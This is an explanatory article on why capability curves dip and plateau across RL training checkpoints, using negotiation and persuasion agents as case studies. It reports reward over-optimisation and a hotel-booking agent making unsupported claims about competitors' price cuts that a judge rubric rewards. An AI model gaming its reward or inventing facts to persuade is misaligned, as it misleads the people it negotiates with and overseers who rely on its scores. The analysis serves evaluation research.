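# Non-monotonic capability development across reinforcement-learning training checkpoints

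## What a checkpoint curve measures

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt a task many times, scoring each attempt, and making higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and testing them in order gives a learning curve. On skills such as negotiation and persuasion, the curve often dips, stalls and climbs again. Researchers have divided these curves into phases such as exploration, skill formation and plateau.

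Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to buy products as cheaply as it could from a second language model. Between the 12th and the 20th of 60 training steps, its deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in an agreement, fell to its lowest level of the run. It then recovered and held at about 90%. The average reward levelled off over the same steps and then went on rising, so the buyer got worse during those eight steps by deal rate but not by average reward. The reward was zero for a failed negotiation and the buyer's share of the available bargaining room for a deal, so fewer deals at better prices could leave the average unchanged. For example, an agent that closes 80% of its negotiations with a share of 0.45 has an average reward of 0.36, as does one that closes 60% with a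 share of 0.60.

### One cycle of training

Researchers call the model under training the policy, because it amounts to a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. In each cycle, the training program draws a batch of prompts and has the policy make several complete attempts, or rollouts, at each. A rollout may be one answer to a mathematics problem or one whole negotiation. Each rollout receives a number, the reward. If a fixed rule computes the reward from the outcome, such as a correct answer or an agreed price, the reward is verifiable; otherwise a second model usually supplies it. The program then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the rollouts that did better than the others more probable. At chosen intervals it saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint. The adjusted policy produces the next batch of rollouts. Liu and colleagues ran 512 negotiations per step,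 eight for each of 64 products.

The policy generates its own training data, so a change in its behaviour also changes what it can learn from next. For example, once a buyer starts opening with very low offers, it trains mostly on negotiations that began that way.

The usual way to compare rollouts is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. For a group with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

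A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std(r) is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In the basic version every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, so a clumsy opening shares the credit for a good close. GRPO also restrains each update. It clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, and a penalty term pulls the policy back towards a reference model (Liu and colleagues set that penalty to zero).

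Four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean reward of 0.25. Their squared deviations average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of the success and lowers that of the failures.

Now suppose all four rewards are equal. Every deviation from the mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation. The formula gives 0/0, which in practice counts as an advantage of zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update whether the policy failed or succeeded all four times.

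*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates how much this matters when rewards are simply right or wrong. If k of G rollouts succeed, the update from that prompt is the contrast between successes and failures, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. The multiplier is largest at an even split and zero when all rollouts succeed or all fail. The paper calls such a group silent. A policy that solves a problem with probability p produces a silent group with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem solved 5% of the time, about two in three groups of eight are silent. Across some 215,000 mathematics problems with known solve rates, the silent share at a group size of eight was 44%. The share also changes during training. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a large open-source training system, reports that prompts with only correct answers keep growing more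 common. A curve can therefore flatten because too many groups are silent, either early in training, when the policy fails every rollout, or late, when it solves every one.

### Ability, tendency and score

A curve like the buyer's combines what the policy can do, what it tends to do, and what the test records. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. The test score is distinct from both. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A policy may have an ability but fail to display it because the prompt was odd or the length limit was too short.

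The difference between ability and tendency has a mathematical side that bears directly on dips. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model of test-taking, in which the probability of success on an item is

P = logistic(a(θ − b)),

with θ the capability, b the difficulty of the item and a the sharpness of the transition. More capability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only when θ lies inside a band. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless agent and a timid agent both choose badly.

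A tendency that moves steadily in one direction can raise a score and then lower it while capability stays the same. One example is how low a buyer opens. The untrained buyer opened close to its budget and overpaid, and training lowered its opening offer until sellers stopped agreeing. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make a similar point about persuasion, where a system with strong communication skills but little inclination to manipulate is less likely to succeed.

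The opposite error is to read a rising score as a new ability. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems on which the model's most frequent answer was correct, but it did not raise pass@k, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in k attempts. The paper interprets this to mean that training made correct answers the model could already produce more likely, without improving its fundamental capabilities. This is early evidence from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks, but it shows that the same checkpoints can look improved or unchanged depending on the metric.

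The choice of measure matters just as much for agents that act over many steps. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, tracked the largest model's performance on a benchmark of command-line tasks during training. The agent got stuck in a loop in 12.9% of trials before reinforcement learning and in 11.6% after it. Within those loops, the share of turns that exactly repeated the previous turn's commands fell from 61.8% to 0.3%, a large change in behaviour that a curve of the loop rate alone would have missed.

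### Training reward and held-out evaluation

The training reward is the quantity that training is meant to increase, usually plotted as an average over each batch. Training already computes it, so recording it takes no extra runs. But it is measured on the training prompts, with the sampling settings and any opponent or scoring model used in training. A held-out evaluation tests a checkpoint on items that training never used, and its conditions can differ too. Liu and colleagues trained on 802 products and held out 128, though they do not state which set produced their curves over the 60 steps. They allowed the buyer 300 tokens per message in training and 4,000 in the final evaluation.

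The two kinds of curve can diverge. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) trained three models on grade-school mathematics and compared how fast each curve approached its own ceiling. With four rollouts per prompt, held-out reward lagged behind training reward throughout for two of the models; with sixteen, the curves were closer together. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed and repaired training runs, describes a more severe case in which one reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising the reward after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped rising or begun to fall.

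Held-out tests take time, so researchers run them less often. Ghosh and colleagues recorded test results every 100 steps, and at the smaller group size they had too few points to fit a curve well. With tests 100 steps apart, the entire 60-step negotiation run, including its dip, would have fallen between two tests.

### Dips, phases and plateaus

The expected score s(t) of the checkpoint at step t is its average score over unlimited repetitions of a test, each with fresh items, rollouts and replies from any opponent. A curve is non-monotonic if s(t) falls over at least one stretch of training and rises elsewhere. The plotted points are only estimates of s(t), so a dip that chance could produce is not enough to show that a curve is non-monotonic. Scores on small tests fluctuate a good deal. Verma describes a 36-item evaluation whose ranking changed when the test grew to 500 items.

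The definition applies to one measure at a time. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives a clear example from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. A 160-million-parameter model had to choose which of two names completes a sentence. Its accuracy fell below chance and then recovered. Over the same period, its average error in predicting ordinary text fell at every checkpoint measured, from 3.734 at step 1,000 to 2.677 at step 10,000, so the model as a whole was not deteriorating.

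The definition also doesn't specify whether a dip is particular to one run or typical of the training method. A second run that differs only in its seed, the number that determines its random choices, may dip later or not at all.

A phase is a stretch of training in which the measures follow one pattern of change, different from the patterns before and after it. In the buyer's weak stretch, for instance, opening offers were at a low, conversations ran long, deals were scarce and reward was flat. Liu and colleagues call the last phase of their run "advanced persuasion", which attributes the observed pattern to a skill and needs separate evidence. A phase can also be visible even if nothing switched inside the policy. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, fit a slow start, a rapid rise and a levelling-off with a single smooth equation.

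A plateau is a stretch in which the expected score hardly changes. It can mean that the policy has reached the level at which training settles or, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, that too many groups have identical rewards for the policy to learn much. Readers can distinguish these two cases by checking the share of prompts whose responses all receive the same reward, but not from the reward curve alone. Sometimes, as with the buyer's reward, a plateau occurs because a gain and a loss offset each other.

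### Three senses of emergence

Researchers often write that a skill "emerged" during training, and the word has at least three meanings. Most of them come from comparisons between small and large models, where the horizontal axis is model size, not training time.

In one sense of the word, emergence is a sudden improvement in capability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. The sharpness of such jumps can depend on the metric.

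An ability can also be called emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extending the earlier trend. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of definitions, treats unpredictability and the size of the jump as separate elements. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists a related but looser sense, in which a model has a property that nobody explicitly trained it for.

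The remaining sense is absence from the starting model, which matters most for reinforcement learning. Under GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, a policy that never succeeds would learn nothing, because every rollout in a group would get the same reward. But learning can begin from rare successes. If the starting policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts, then with 64 groups of eight rollouts per step, about one group every two steps will contain a success. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this in a puzzle environment with small models trained from scratch. Whether learning took off depended on how often the right action succeeded under the starting model and on how much experience of those successes training provided. Across 910 runs, changes to the training recipe moved the threshold for learning, but it still depended on these two quantities.

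That result also shows that the senses of emergence are distinct, because the count predicts take-off before training starts. An ability can be nearly absent at first and still appear when predicted. Emergence during training is therefore best defined as the appearance of an ability that earlier checkpoints lacked or almost never showed, whether or not it was sudden or surprising. Krakauer and colleagues argue that abrupt gains have little to do with emergence in its technical sense, which requires a new and simpler internal organisation, and that "learning" describes most of the reported cases well enough.

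### Where a dip can come from

A fall in a checkpoint curve has several possible sources:

- Chance: the test happened to draw harder items or unluckier rollouts for that checkpoint.
- A changed test: someone altered the items, the prompt, the length limit or the scoring between checkpoints.
- A trade-off between parts of a skill: the agent gets better prices and closes fewer deals.
- A changed opponent: the other side plays differently, and the same policy earns less.
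- An exploited reward: the policy has found a way to raise the training reward that lowers the quality under test.
- A real loss of ability: the policy can no longer do what an earlier checkpoint could, even under suitable conditions.

Chance and changes to the test produce measurement artefacts, which are features of the curve that don't reflect a change in capability. Trade-offs and exploited rewards do change the model's behaviour, but the old ability may remain and may reappear with more attempts or a different prompt. Showing that an ability has really been lost therefore requires a test that gives the later checkpoint every chance to succeed.

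AI developers test models for persuasion, among other capabilities, on safety grounds, and a test of one checkpoint may miss a higher score at another. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), for example, AI agents retrained small language models over several rounds, and in 24 of 45 settings performance later fell below its level in the round with the highest proxy gain.

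## Persuasion scored by a language-model judge

When testers have only an agent's side of a conversation, they can't count deals, so they often use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. Such a judge's scores for an agent that phones hotels and asks them to lower their room prices form a curve with three explicit training phases.

### The hotel agent and its rewards

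Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, trained the agent for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel-booking platform. Each call starts from a work order with a room, a date and a target price. More urgent orders also give a higher price that the platform would still accept. Suppose the target is 100 yuan and the limit is 120. If the hotel offers 110, the agent should argue once for 100 and then take 110. If the hotel offers 130, the agent may try two rounds of persuasion and must then end the call. The agent may not invent facts, promise extra bookings or offer any service other than changing the price.

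The starting model was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. It was trained on 6,632 preference samples, each containing a partial dialogue, a better next reply and a worse one. Business experts collected 252 of them from live calls, language specialists annotated 3,178, and Fliggy's own negotiators annotated 1,211. The remaining 1,991 began as ordinary example dialogues, which the negotiators turned into preference pairs. In one pair, the hotel has just refused 140 yuan. The preferred reply says that nearby hotels are lowering their prices and proposes 152, while the rejected reply only asks whether 152 would be all right.

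Three sources supply the reward. A reward model, trained on the preference pairs, scores how much people would like a reply. A judge model then works through a list of deductions: 5 points for ignoring an angry manager or for clumsy wording, 20 for accepting a price above the limit, 30 for treating silence as consent. Finally, simple programs look for faults such as leaked reasoning, mixed languages and repeated phrases. Training adds the judge's score to the programs' score and clips the sum to the range from −n to n, with n = 100. The result, E, scales the reward model's score:

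R_total = R_model (1 ± E/n).

The sign is plus when R_model is positive and minus when it is negative, so deductions always lower the total. For example, 30 points of deductions change a preference score of +2 to 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and a score of −2 to −2 × 1.3 = −2.6.

The judge can return only zero or a negative number, so it can only lower a reply's score. Deductions are proportional to the preference score. For example, accepting a price above the limit removes 20% of a positive preference score, so the deduction is large for a reply that the reward model scores highly and almost nothing for one that it scores near zero. The judge is also instructed to return zero if the agent had already made a mistake earlier in the dialogue, so the new reply receives no deduction.

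The 2025 version adds that the total stays at zero whenever R_model or E is zero. The formula does give zero when R_model is zero, but when E is zero it returns R_model unchanged. A rule that gave zero to every reply without deductions would also discard the best examples. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) print both the formula and the zero case differently in the revised version, which has the same title. Readers therefore can't be certain which number the training raised, and the shape of the curve depends on that number.

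The training method resembles proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO is based on. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each rollout's reward with that prediction. The hotel agent's training does not compare rollouts within groups, so the silent groups that can flatten a GRPO curve cannot explain a flat stretch here. The learning-rate warm-up lasted only two steps, so it cannot explain a slow start either.

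### Three phases in 190 steps

To track the agent's progress, Zhuang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, score 20 dialogues out of 100. They dropped the highest and lowest scores and drew smoothed fits. They divided the curve into steps 0 to 30, 30 to 100 and 100 to 190, and reported a late gain of about 14 points, or roughly 30%.

The first version names the phases but calls them "heuristic", and describes the curve as "non-monotonic but clearly upward". The revision keeps the phase boundaries but drops the names and the description of the curve. This deletion is not evidence against the phases, because authors cut sentences for length as well as out of doubt. The published paper gives two boundaries but says very little about how the phases differ.

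The phase boundaries in the hotel agent's run rest on a single score, whereas several measures changed together in the buyer's weak stretch. Each phase is defined by a change in the score's slope, which depends on the smoothing. Smoothing turns a sudden jump into a ramp, and it can turn a chance run of high and low scores into a gentle wave. Twenty dialogues is also a small sample for locating a change in slope. Dropping the extreme scores steadies the average, but it may remove the worst reply of the batch, where an invented promise or a misread price would do the most damage.

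It is also somewhat unclear how the curve relates to the agent tested later. The paper reports two passes through the data for each reinforcement-learning method, with 128 samples per batch. If the prompts were the 6,632 preference samples, two passes would take about 104 steps, so a curve that reaches step 190 would need a longer run or a larger set of prompts.

### What the rubric measures

DeepSeek-R1's instructions list 13 qualities of a good negotiation script. The judge marks each from 1 to 5, and the total score is the sum of weight × mark / 5, with weights that add up to 100. Showing the hotel what it stands to gain has the largest weight, 15. Being specific, offering evidence and anchoring on a target price are weighted 10 each, concessions and tone 8 each, and urgency 7. The other six qualities have weights between 4 and 6, including truthfulness at 5.

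The lowest mark is 1, so the worst possible script still scores 20, which makes the 30% gain hard to interpret. If 14 points is a 30% gain, the starting score was about 47. That is 27 points above the minimum, so measured from the minimum, the gain is about 50%. A script gains 14 points if its mark on every quality rises by 0.7.

The judge reads the task's goals, the dialogue so far and one newly generated script, before the hotel has replied to it. The instructions ask the judge to estimate whether the negotiation will succeed, but the curve plots the total score for the 13 qualities. A rising curve therefore means that DeepSeek-R1 rated the later scripts as better written. It doesn't show whether any hotel lowered a price. Checking agreed prices against the limits in the work orders would be a stricter measure, but it would require a real or simulated hotel that replies.

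The rubric also conflicts with the agent's instructions. It rewards exchange conditions, trial periods with an option to go back, and supporting data, but the instructions forbid guarantees, data reports and other services, and limit the agent to one argument at a time. An agent that follows them would struggle to earn full marks for concessions or for reducing the hotel's risk. Its score could level off below 100, at the maximum the instructions allow, while its skill kept growing in ways the rubric doesn't measure. Some of a rise in score could likewise come from following the instructions less strictly.

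Other parts of the rubric overlap with the training reward. The training judge deducts points for ignoring a manager's feelings, failing to press for a lower price and giving replies that do not fit the conversation. The test judge gives points for tone, a clear request and a clear structure. The reward model learned from pairs in which people preferred replies that attached a reason to the price, and the rubric rewards reasons under several headings. A gain on such a test shows that training moved the agent in the intended direction and that a second judge could detect the change, but it is weak evidence of a general ability to persuade because the test shares so many criteria with the reward. The test rubric also has no separate heading for some of the most serious mistakes on the training judge's list, such as taking silence for agreement.

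This overlap can mislead when the agent cites evidence. Zhuang and colleagues present several outputs as better than the human-written reference answers. In one, the agent has asked an e-sports hotel to charge 128 yuan and received no response. It then claims that "several nearby e-sports hotels have already lowered prices" and that the hotel has almost no exposure on the platform. The preceding dialogue doesn't mention such price cuts, and according to its instructions, the agent knows only the target and current prices. The human-written answer only repeats the request.

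DeepSeek-R1 has no access to the local hotel market. The rubric discourages unsupported assertions, but a comparison with competitors also earns marks for evidence, which has twice the weight of truthfulness. If the claim raises the evidence mark from 1 to 4 and lowers the truthfulness mark from 5 to 3, the script gains 6 points and loses 2. The preference data also favor such claims, as the pair about the 152-yuan offer shows. A policy that learned to assert price cuts more often could score higher on this curve without getting better at finding true reasons for a discount.

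### Expert ratings and a field test

A task expert, a linguist and a computer scientist also judged the finished agent, agreeing on ratings for 30 complete conversations from live use, about 150 turns. On their scale, 3 means minor issues, 4 no issues and 5 excellent. The trained agent averaged 4.63, the base model 3.43 and a version trained with GRPO 4.30. Twenty of the trained agent's conversations contained at least one excellent reply, against 13 for the GRPO version. The same experts reviewed 45 dialogues chosen because an earlier model had gone wrong in them, and found that the agent fixed 42 of them, including 34 cleanly.

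Zeng and colleagues also ran a field test with 9,653 real conversations, in which Fliggy split the calls between the new agent and its existing intent-recognition system. The new agent raised task success from 19.32% to 25.26% and the response rate by 12.14 percentage points. This is much stronger evidence than the judge's score, since it comes from real hotels and counts completed tasks. The relative gain in task success, about 31%, isn't comparable to the 30% gain on the judge's scale, because the two figures compare different systems on different measures.

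The ratings and the field test support the claim that the finished agent is good at its job, but they provide little evidence about the phases. The experts compared methods by their best-performing checkpoint, which biases the result upward, so their ratings show only that training ended above where it began. A steady climb, a single jump at step 40 or a dip followed by a recovery would all be consistent with those ratings. The field test also used a different kind of system as its baseline. Part of the 5.94-point gain may come from replacing that system with a large language model, and an untrained Qwen3-32B might have achieved some of it. To test the phases, Fliggy would have to use checkpoints from around steps 30, 100 and 190 in comparable calls.

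### Persuaders rewarded for changing a listener's stance

A persuader can also train against a listener. Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained models with 3 billion parameters to argue for a claim in front of a second language model, which reports its own attitude after every turn. Because language models sometimes agree with a claim and also with its opposite, the listener rates both on a scale from 0 to 4. Its agreement is

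S = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) / 8.

The main reward is the change in S after the persuader's turn, divided by how far S was from full agreement (1) before the turn. Raising S from 0.25 to 0.5 therefore earns 0.33, while an equal increase from 0.75 to 1 earns 1. Small extra terms discourage repetition, excessive length and bad formatting.

This method rewards an effect on the listener, whereas the hotel study's test judge graded style. The reward curve still does not directly track attitude change. If the persuader gets better at opening a conversation, its later turns start from a higher S, and a shift of the same size earns more.

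*ToMAP* takes its name from theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think. The full system gives the persuader three likely counterclaims and an estimate of how strongly the listener holds each. Han and colleagues plotted smoothed curves over 200 training steps for the full system and simpler variants, showing reward, repetition, argument length and the length of the private reasoning before each argument. They did not name distinct phases of training. Reward rose in every variant, and from the middle of training it was higher for the full system than for the others. The full system's reasoning also grew longer, while its arguments stayed about as long as those of the other variants.

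The repetition curve comes closest to showing a loss of capability. Without the theory-of-mind information, the persuader repeated itself more towards the end of training, and up to 12% of its eight-token sequences overlapped with earlier turns. The repetition penalty was unlikely to prevent this, because it applies only to overlap above 10% and has a weight of 0.1. An overlap of 12% therefore lowers the reward by 0.002, while persuasion rewards can reach 1. The repetition may have made the persuader less effective in longer conversations. Each side spoke three times in training. When the researchers extended the conversations to ten turns per side, this persuader's effect levelled off and even declined, while the full system's effect kept growing.

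The result also depends on the listener. Plain reinforcement learning on a Qwen2.5 model raised the average shift in agreement from 8.4 to 14.7 percentage points with the listener used in training, but lowered it from 21.5 to 16.2 with Phi-4, a listener not used in training. With the theory-of-mind information, the average shift with Phi-4 was 22.0, about the same as for the untrained model. A version trained from a Llama model improved with both listeners, so the method does not always cause this loss. But if the Qwen checkpoints had been tested only on the training listener, their scores would have risen even though the finished model had become less persuasive with Phi-4. To check the listener's reports, human experts read 100 of the conversations and inferred the same attitude the listener had reported in 78% of them. This check does not show whether the conversations would have changed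 people's own minds.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) approaches persuasion through game theory. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and a rational receiver updates its belief and acts. Because the receiver knows the rule, its belief after the message, μ, can vary but must average to its belief before the message, μ₀: E[μ] = μ₀. The sender persuades by choosing a rule that raises the belief, as often as possible, just to the level at which the receiver acts. If the receiver starts with a 30% belief and acts at 50%, a rule can bring the belief to 50% in three cases out of five and to 0% in the other two, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

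The experiments use a simpler version of the theory. The receiver is a language model that states its position on a claim on a seven-point scale, and the sender's reward is the improvement over the starting position. The reward depends only on the receiver's position, not on whether the claim is true. In this respect it is similar to *ToMAP*'s reward, but it does not adjust for how much room the position had left to improve.

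Cheng and You trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters with PPO and with GRPO, on about 2,700 examples. They plot the validation reward as a 50-step moving average and describe no phases. The averaging alone would hide many of them. An eight-step dip like the buyer's would appear at no more than 16% of its real depth. The total gain was also small. Over three rounds of conversation with the training receiver, either method raised the average shift from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a scale from 1 to 7, so any phases would have to fit within 0.17 of a point. Changing the receiver made far more difference than training did. With a Mistral model as receiver, the untrained sender already achieved a shift of 1.34 points, and PPO raised this to 1.67.

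These two studies name no phases, but this does not count against the hotel agent's phases, because neither study was designed to find them and both use smoothed curves. It does mean that nobody has reproduced the three-part pattern in another persuader, and that the closest comparisons do not independently support boundaries at steps 30 and 100.

### Belief, agreement and a judge in the same run

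*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkpoints on outcomes while keeping a judge in the reward. This more recent study, by a different group from the one that trained the buyer, used a persuader with 4 billion parameters and a simulated listener with a hidden personality. The listener can accept, accept on one condition, reject or leave the matter open. The reward combines this outcome with a judge's score for strategy and the change in the listener's belief, which is weighted by λ. To measure belief, the training program asks the listener three yes-or-no questions after each turn, such as whether it feels more open to the proposal, and subtracts the probability of "no" from that of "yes". The questions never enter the conversation.

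The researchers did one training run for each of three values of λ and tested seven checkpoints on the same 120 held-out scenarios. In the table, final belief ranges from −1 to +1.

| λ | Step | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 21.7% | 23.3% | +0.46 |
| 0 | 80 | 35.8% | 20.8% | +0.56 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 52.5% | 20.8% | +0.67 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 50.8% | 14.2% | +0.56 |
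| 1 | 50 | 30.0% | 34.2% | +0.67 |
| 1 | 60 | 25.0% | 30.0% | +0.58 |
| 1 | 80 | 17.5% | 43.3% | +0.58 |

With λ = 1, full acceptance fell from 36 conversations to 30 and then to 21. The overall drop is a little over two standard errors if the checkpoints' results are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though this is a single run. Acceptance on the training scenarios rose between steps 60 and 80, so the training curve would not have shown the decline.

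The shape of the decline depends on the measure of success. Full and conditional acceptance together fell from 64.2% to 55.0%, then rose to 60.8%. Final belief fell and then stayed level. By step 80, the persuader still moved listeners most of the way to acceptance, but left more of them at conditional acceptance. This looks like a change in how the policy tends to end conversations, and there is no evidence in the data that it had lost the ability to persuade.

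An analysis of 5,108 messages suggests why. Spelling out who does what and by when was the move most strongly associated with full acceptance, but it was the worst for the belief reward. Open questions about the listener's concerns were the best for the belief reward but had no significant association with acceptance. Final belief also did not predict acceptance across the seven checkpoints. A persuader can get better at making listeners feel understood while winning their agreement less often, and a test that measured only whether listeners felt understood would miss the decline.

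The judge's instructions cover only the persuader's strategy, not whether it succeeded, much as the hotel rubric covers only the script. During training with λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, strategy scores and outcome rewards tended to rise together, with correlations of about 0.5. With λ = 1, the run in which held-out acceptance fell, the correlation was −0.29. Liu, Shen and colleagues treat this as an early warning that the belief term had too much weight. A judge's score can therefore rise with success in one run but not in another that differs by a single setting. The hotel agent's scores would need to be compared with agreed prices at each checkpoint before the phases in its curve could count as phases of persuasion.

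## Negotiation agents scored by the deals they make

If the experimenters know both sides' private limits, they can score a negotiated price without a judge model by calculating the surplus share, the part of the available bargaining room that the agent captured. Liu and colleagues scored their buyer this way in both training and testing, so the dip between steps 12 and 20 of its run reflects worse outcomes rather than lower ratings of its style.

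### The buyer's task and its reward

The buyer and the seller were both copies of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, and only the buyer was trained. The products came from 930 Amazon listings in 18 categories. Each listing had a description, a list price, a cost that only the seller saw and a budget that only the buyer saw. The buyer could send at most six messages. Each message contained a thought hidden from the other side, a short piece of dialogue, and a formal action, such as an offer of $25, an acceptance or an exit. Because the action included the price, a program could read the outcome without interpreting the conversation.

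For a deal at price P, with a budget B and a cost C, the reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

The buyer earns 1 if it pays only the seller's cost and 0 if it spends its whole budget. A negotiation without a deal also earns 0. An offer above the budget or a message in the wrong format ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. For some products the budget is below the cost, so any deal would give a negative reward and the buyer does best by walking away. The program blocks seller replies with a price below cost, which prevents the buyer from profiting from a seller's mistake.

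Liu and colleagues present two negotiations over the same bottle of cologne, with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, which leaves $32.76 of bargaining room. The untrained buyer opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, it offered $56, said this was its maximum budget, and bought at that price, for a reward of 0. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and closed at $30, for a reward of (56 − 30) / 32.76 = 0.79. A buyer rarely pays less than its opening offer, so opening at $50 limited the untrained buyer's reward to about (56 − 50) / 32.76 = 0.18.

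### Four phases, metric by metric

Liu and colleagues call steps 0 to 12 "aggressive greed". The opening offer started close to the budget and fell steeply, while the surplus share and the average reward rose. Offers above the budget, which the untrained model made in about 10% of its test negotiations, almost disappeared within the first few steps.

The buyer performed poorly during the "temporary deadlock" of steps 12 to 20. It opened with very low offers, conversations ran long, few ended in a deal, and the reward stayed flat. The surplus share also dipped.

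During the "rational concession" phase, from steps 20 to 30, the opening offer rose a little and then steadied. The deal rate recovered and the reward began to climb again.

The last phase, "advanced persuasion", covers steps 30 to 60. The buyer's opening offer fell again, but the deal rate stayed at about 90% and the reward kept rising. In the deadlock 20 steps earlier, a similar drop had lost the buyer many deals.

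Liu and colleagues then tested the final buyer four times on each of the 128 held-out products. Its deal rate was 92.0%, against 73.4% for the untrained model, and its surplus share was 0.839, against 0.239. GPT-5.4, a much larger model from OpenAI, closed almost as many deals when it played the buyer with high reasoning effort, but its surplus share was only 0.438. The final buyer is therefore better than the untrained one however one weighs deals against prices.

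### Deal rate times surplus share

The average reward is the deal rate multiplied by the average surplus share on closed deals, leaving aside violations and products on which no good deal is possible. For the GPT-5.4 buyer, this gives 0.918 × 0.438 = 0.402, which matches its reported reward. For the trained buyer, it gives 0.771, compared with a reported reward of 0.766.

A flat reward can therefore hide a large change. If an agent's deal rate falls from 0.7 to 0.4 while its surplus share rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the product of the two stays at 0.28.

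The product may also explain why a fixed reward can push the deal rate down and later back up. Harder bargaining increases the product if the surplus share grows by a larger factor than the deal rate shrinks. Raising the share from 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies it by 1.5, so the buyer gains even if it loses almost a third of its deals. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 multiplies it by only 1.14, so the buyer gains only if it loses less than an eighth of them. The untrained buyer's share was about 0.24, so early in training it could gain by opening low even if many sellers refused. As its share rose, it gave up more reward with each lost deal. This is an inference from the formula, but it fits Liu and colleagues' account, in which the buyer learned that a moderate, reliable reward was better than the risk of deadlock.

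The paper's explanation for the stall is that a few very good deals offset the many zeros from failed negotiations. That requires the surplus share on closed deals to rise as the deal rate falls, but the reported curve for the surplus share dips over the same steps. If both factors fall, so does their product. For example, going from 0.7 × 0.4 to 0.6 × 0.35 lowers the reward from 0.28 to 0.21. Fewer violations could make up the difference, but the buyer had almost stopped exceeding its budget by then. It also learned to avoid bad deals on products whose cost exceeded its budget, which raises the average reward without affecting the deal rate, but such products seem too rare for this to matter much.

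Another possibility is that the plotted share does not match Liu and colleagues' definition, which covers only closed deals. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer closed 75% of its negotiations, and its reported share and reward were both 0.408. A share of 0.408 on closed deals would have given a reward of 0.75 × 0.408 = 0.306. The numbers agree if the share counts failed negotiations as zero, in which case the buyer captured 0.408 / 0.75 = 0.54 of the room when it did close. Its results with two hostile sellers show the same pattern. If the training curve also counted failures as zero, its dip would partly reflect the dip in the deal rate. The flat reward would still need an explanation, because a share calculated this way nearly equals the reward.

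Even a share calculated only on closed deals is hard to compare between checkpoints, because each checkpoint closes a different set of deals. Suppose a buyer captures 0.8 of the surplus from each of five flexible sellers and 0.4 from each of five stubborn ones. Its average share is 0.6. A later checkpoint does equally well with the flexible sellers but closes no deals with the stubborn ones. Its share rises to 0.8, although it got no better price from any seller. If a third checkpoint closes the stubborn sellers' deals again, at 0.3 each, its share drops to 0.55 even though it has improved on the second checkpoint. The average over all ten negotiations, counting failed ones as zero, rises from 0.40 to 0.55. Comparing prices only on products that both checkpoints bought, and reporting the deal rate separately, would avoid the problem.

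The fall in the buyer's deal rate therefore looks like a trade-off between two parts of the skill. Its opening offers had changed, but there is little reason to think that it could no longer close a deal. A direct test would take a checkpoint from around step 16, fix its opening offer at a moderate level and let it negotiate from there. If the deal rate returned to its earlier level, that would show the buyer could still reach agreement.

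### Whether the last phase is persuasion

After step 30, the buyer opened lower without losing deals, so the way it followed up its opening offers must have improved. Liu and colleagues credit its language and describe a buyer that keeps the seller engaged over many turns. But a better sequence of prices could produce the same curves. For example, a buyer might learn to make a large concession after the first refusal, or to stop just above the lowest price the seller will take.

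The evidence from conversation length is mixed. In the main text, Liu and colleagues write that conversations grew longer in the last phase, and take this as a sign that the buyer was persuading sellers to lower their prices. In the appendix, they plot products with and without a possible deal separately. Where a deal was possible, conversations were longest around step 20 and then settled at a lower level. They stayed longer where no deal was possible and persuasion could not have produced a good outcome.

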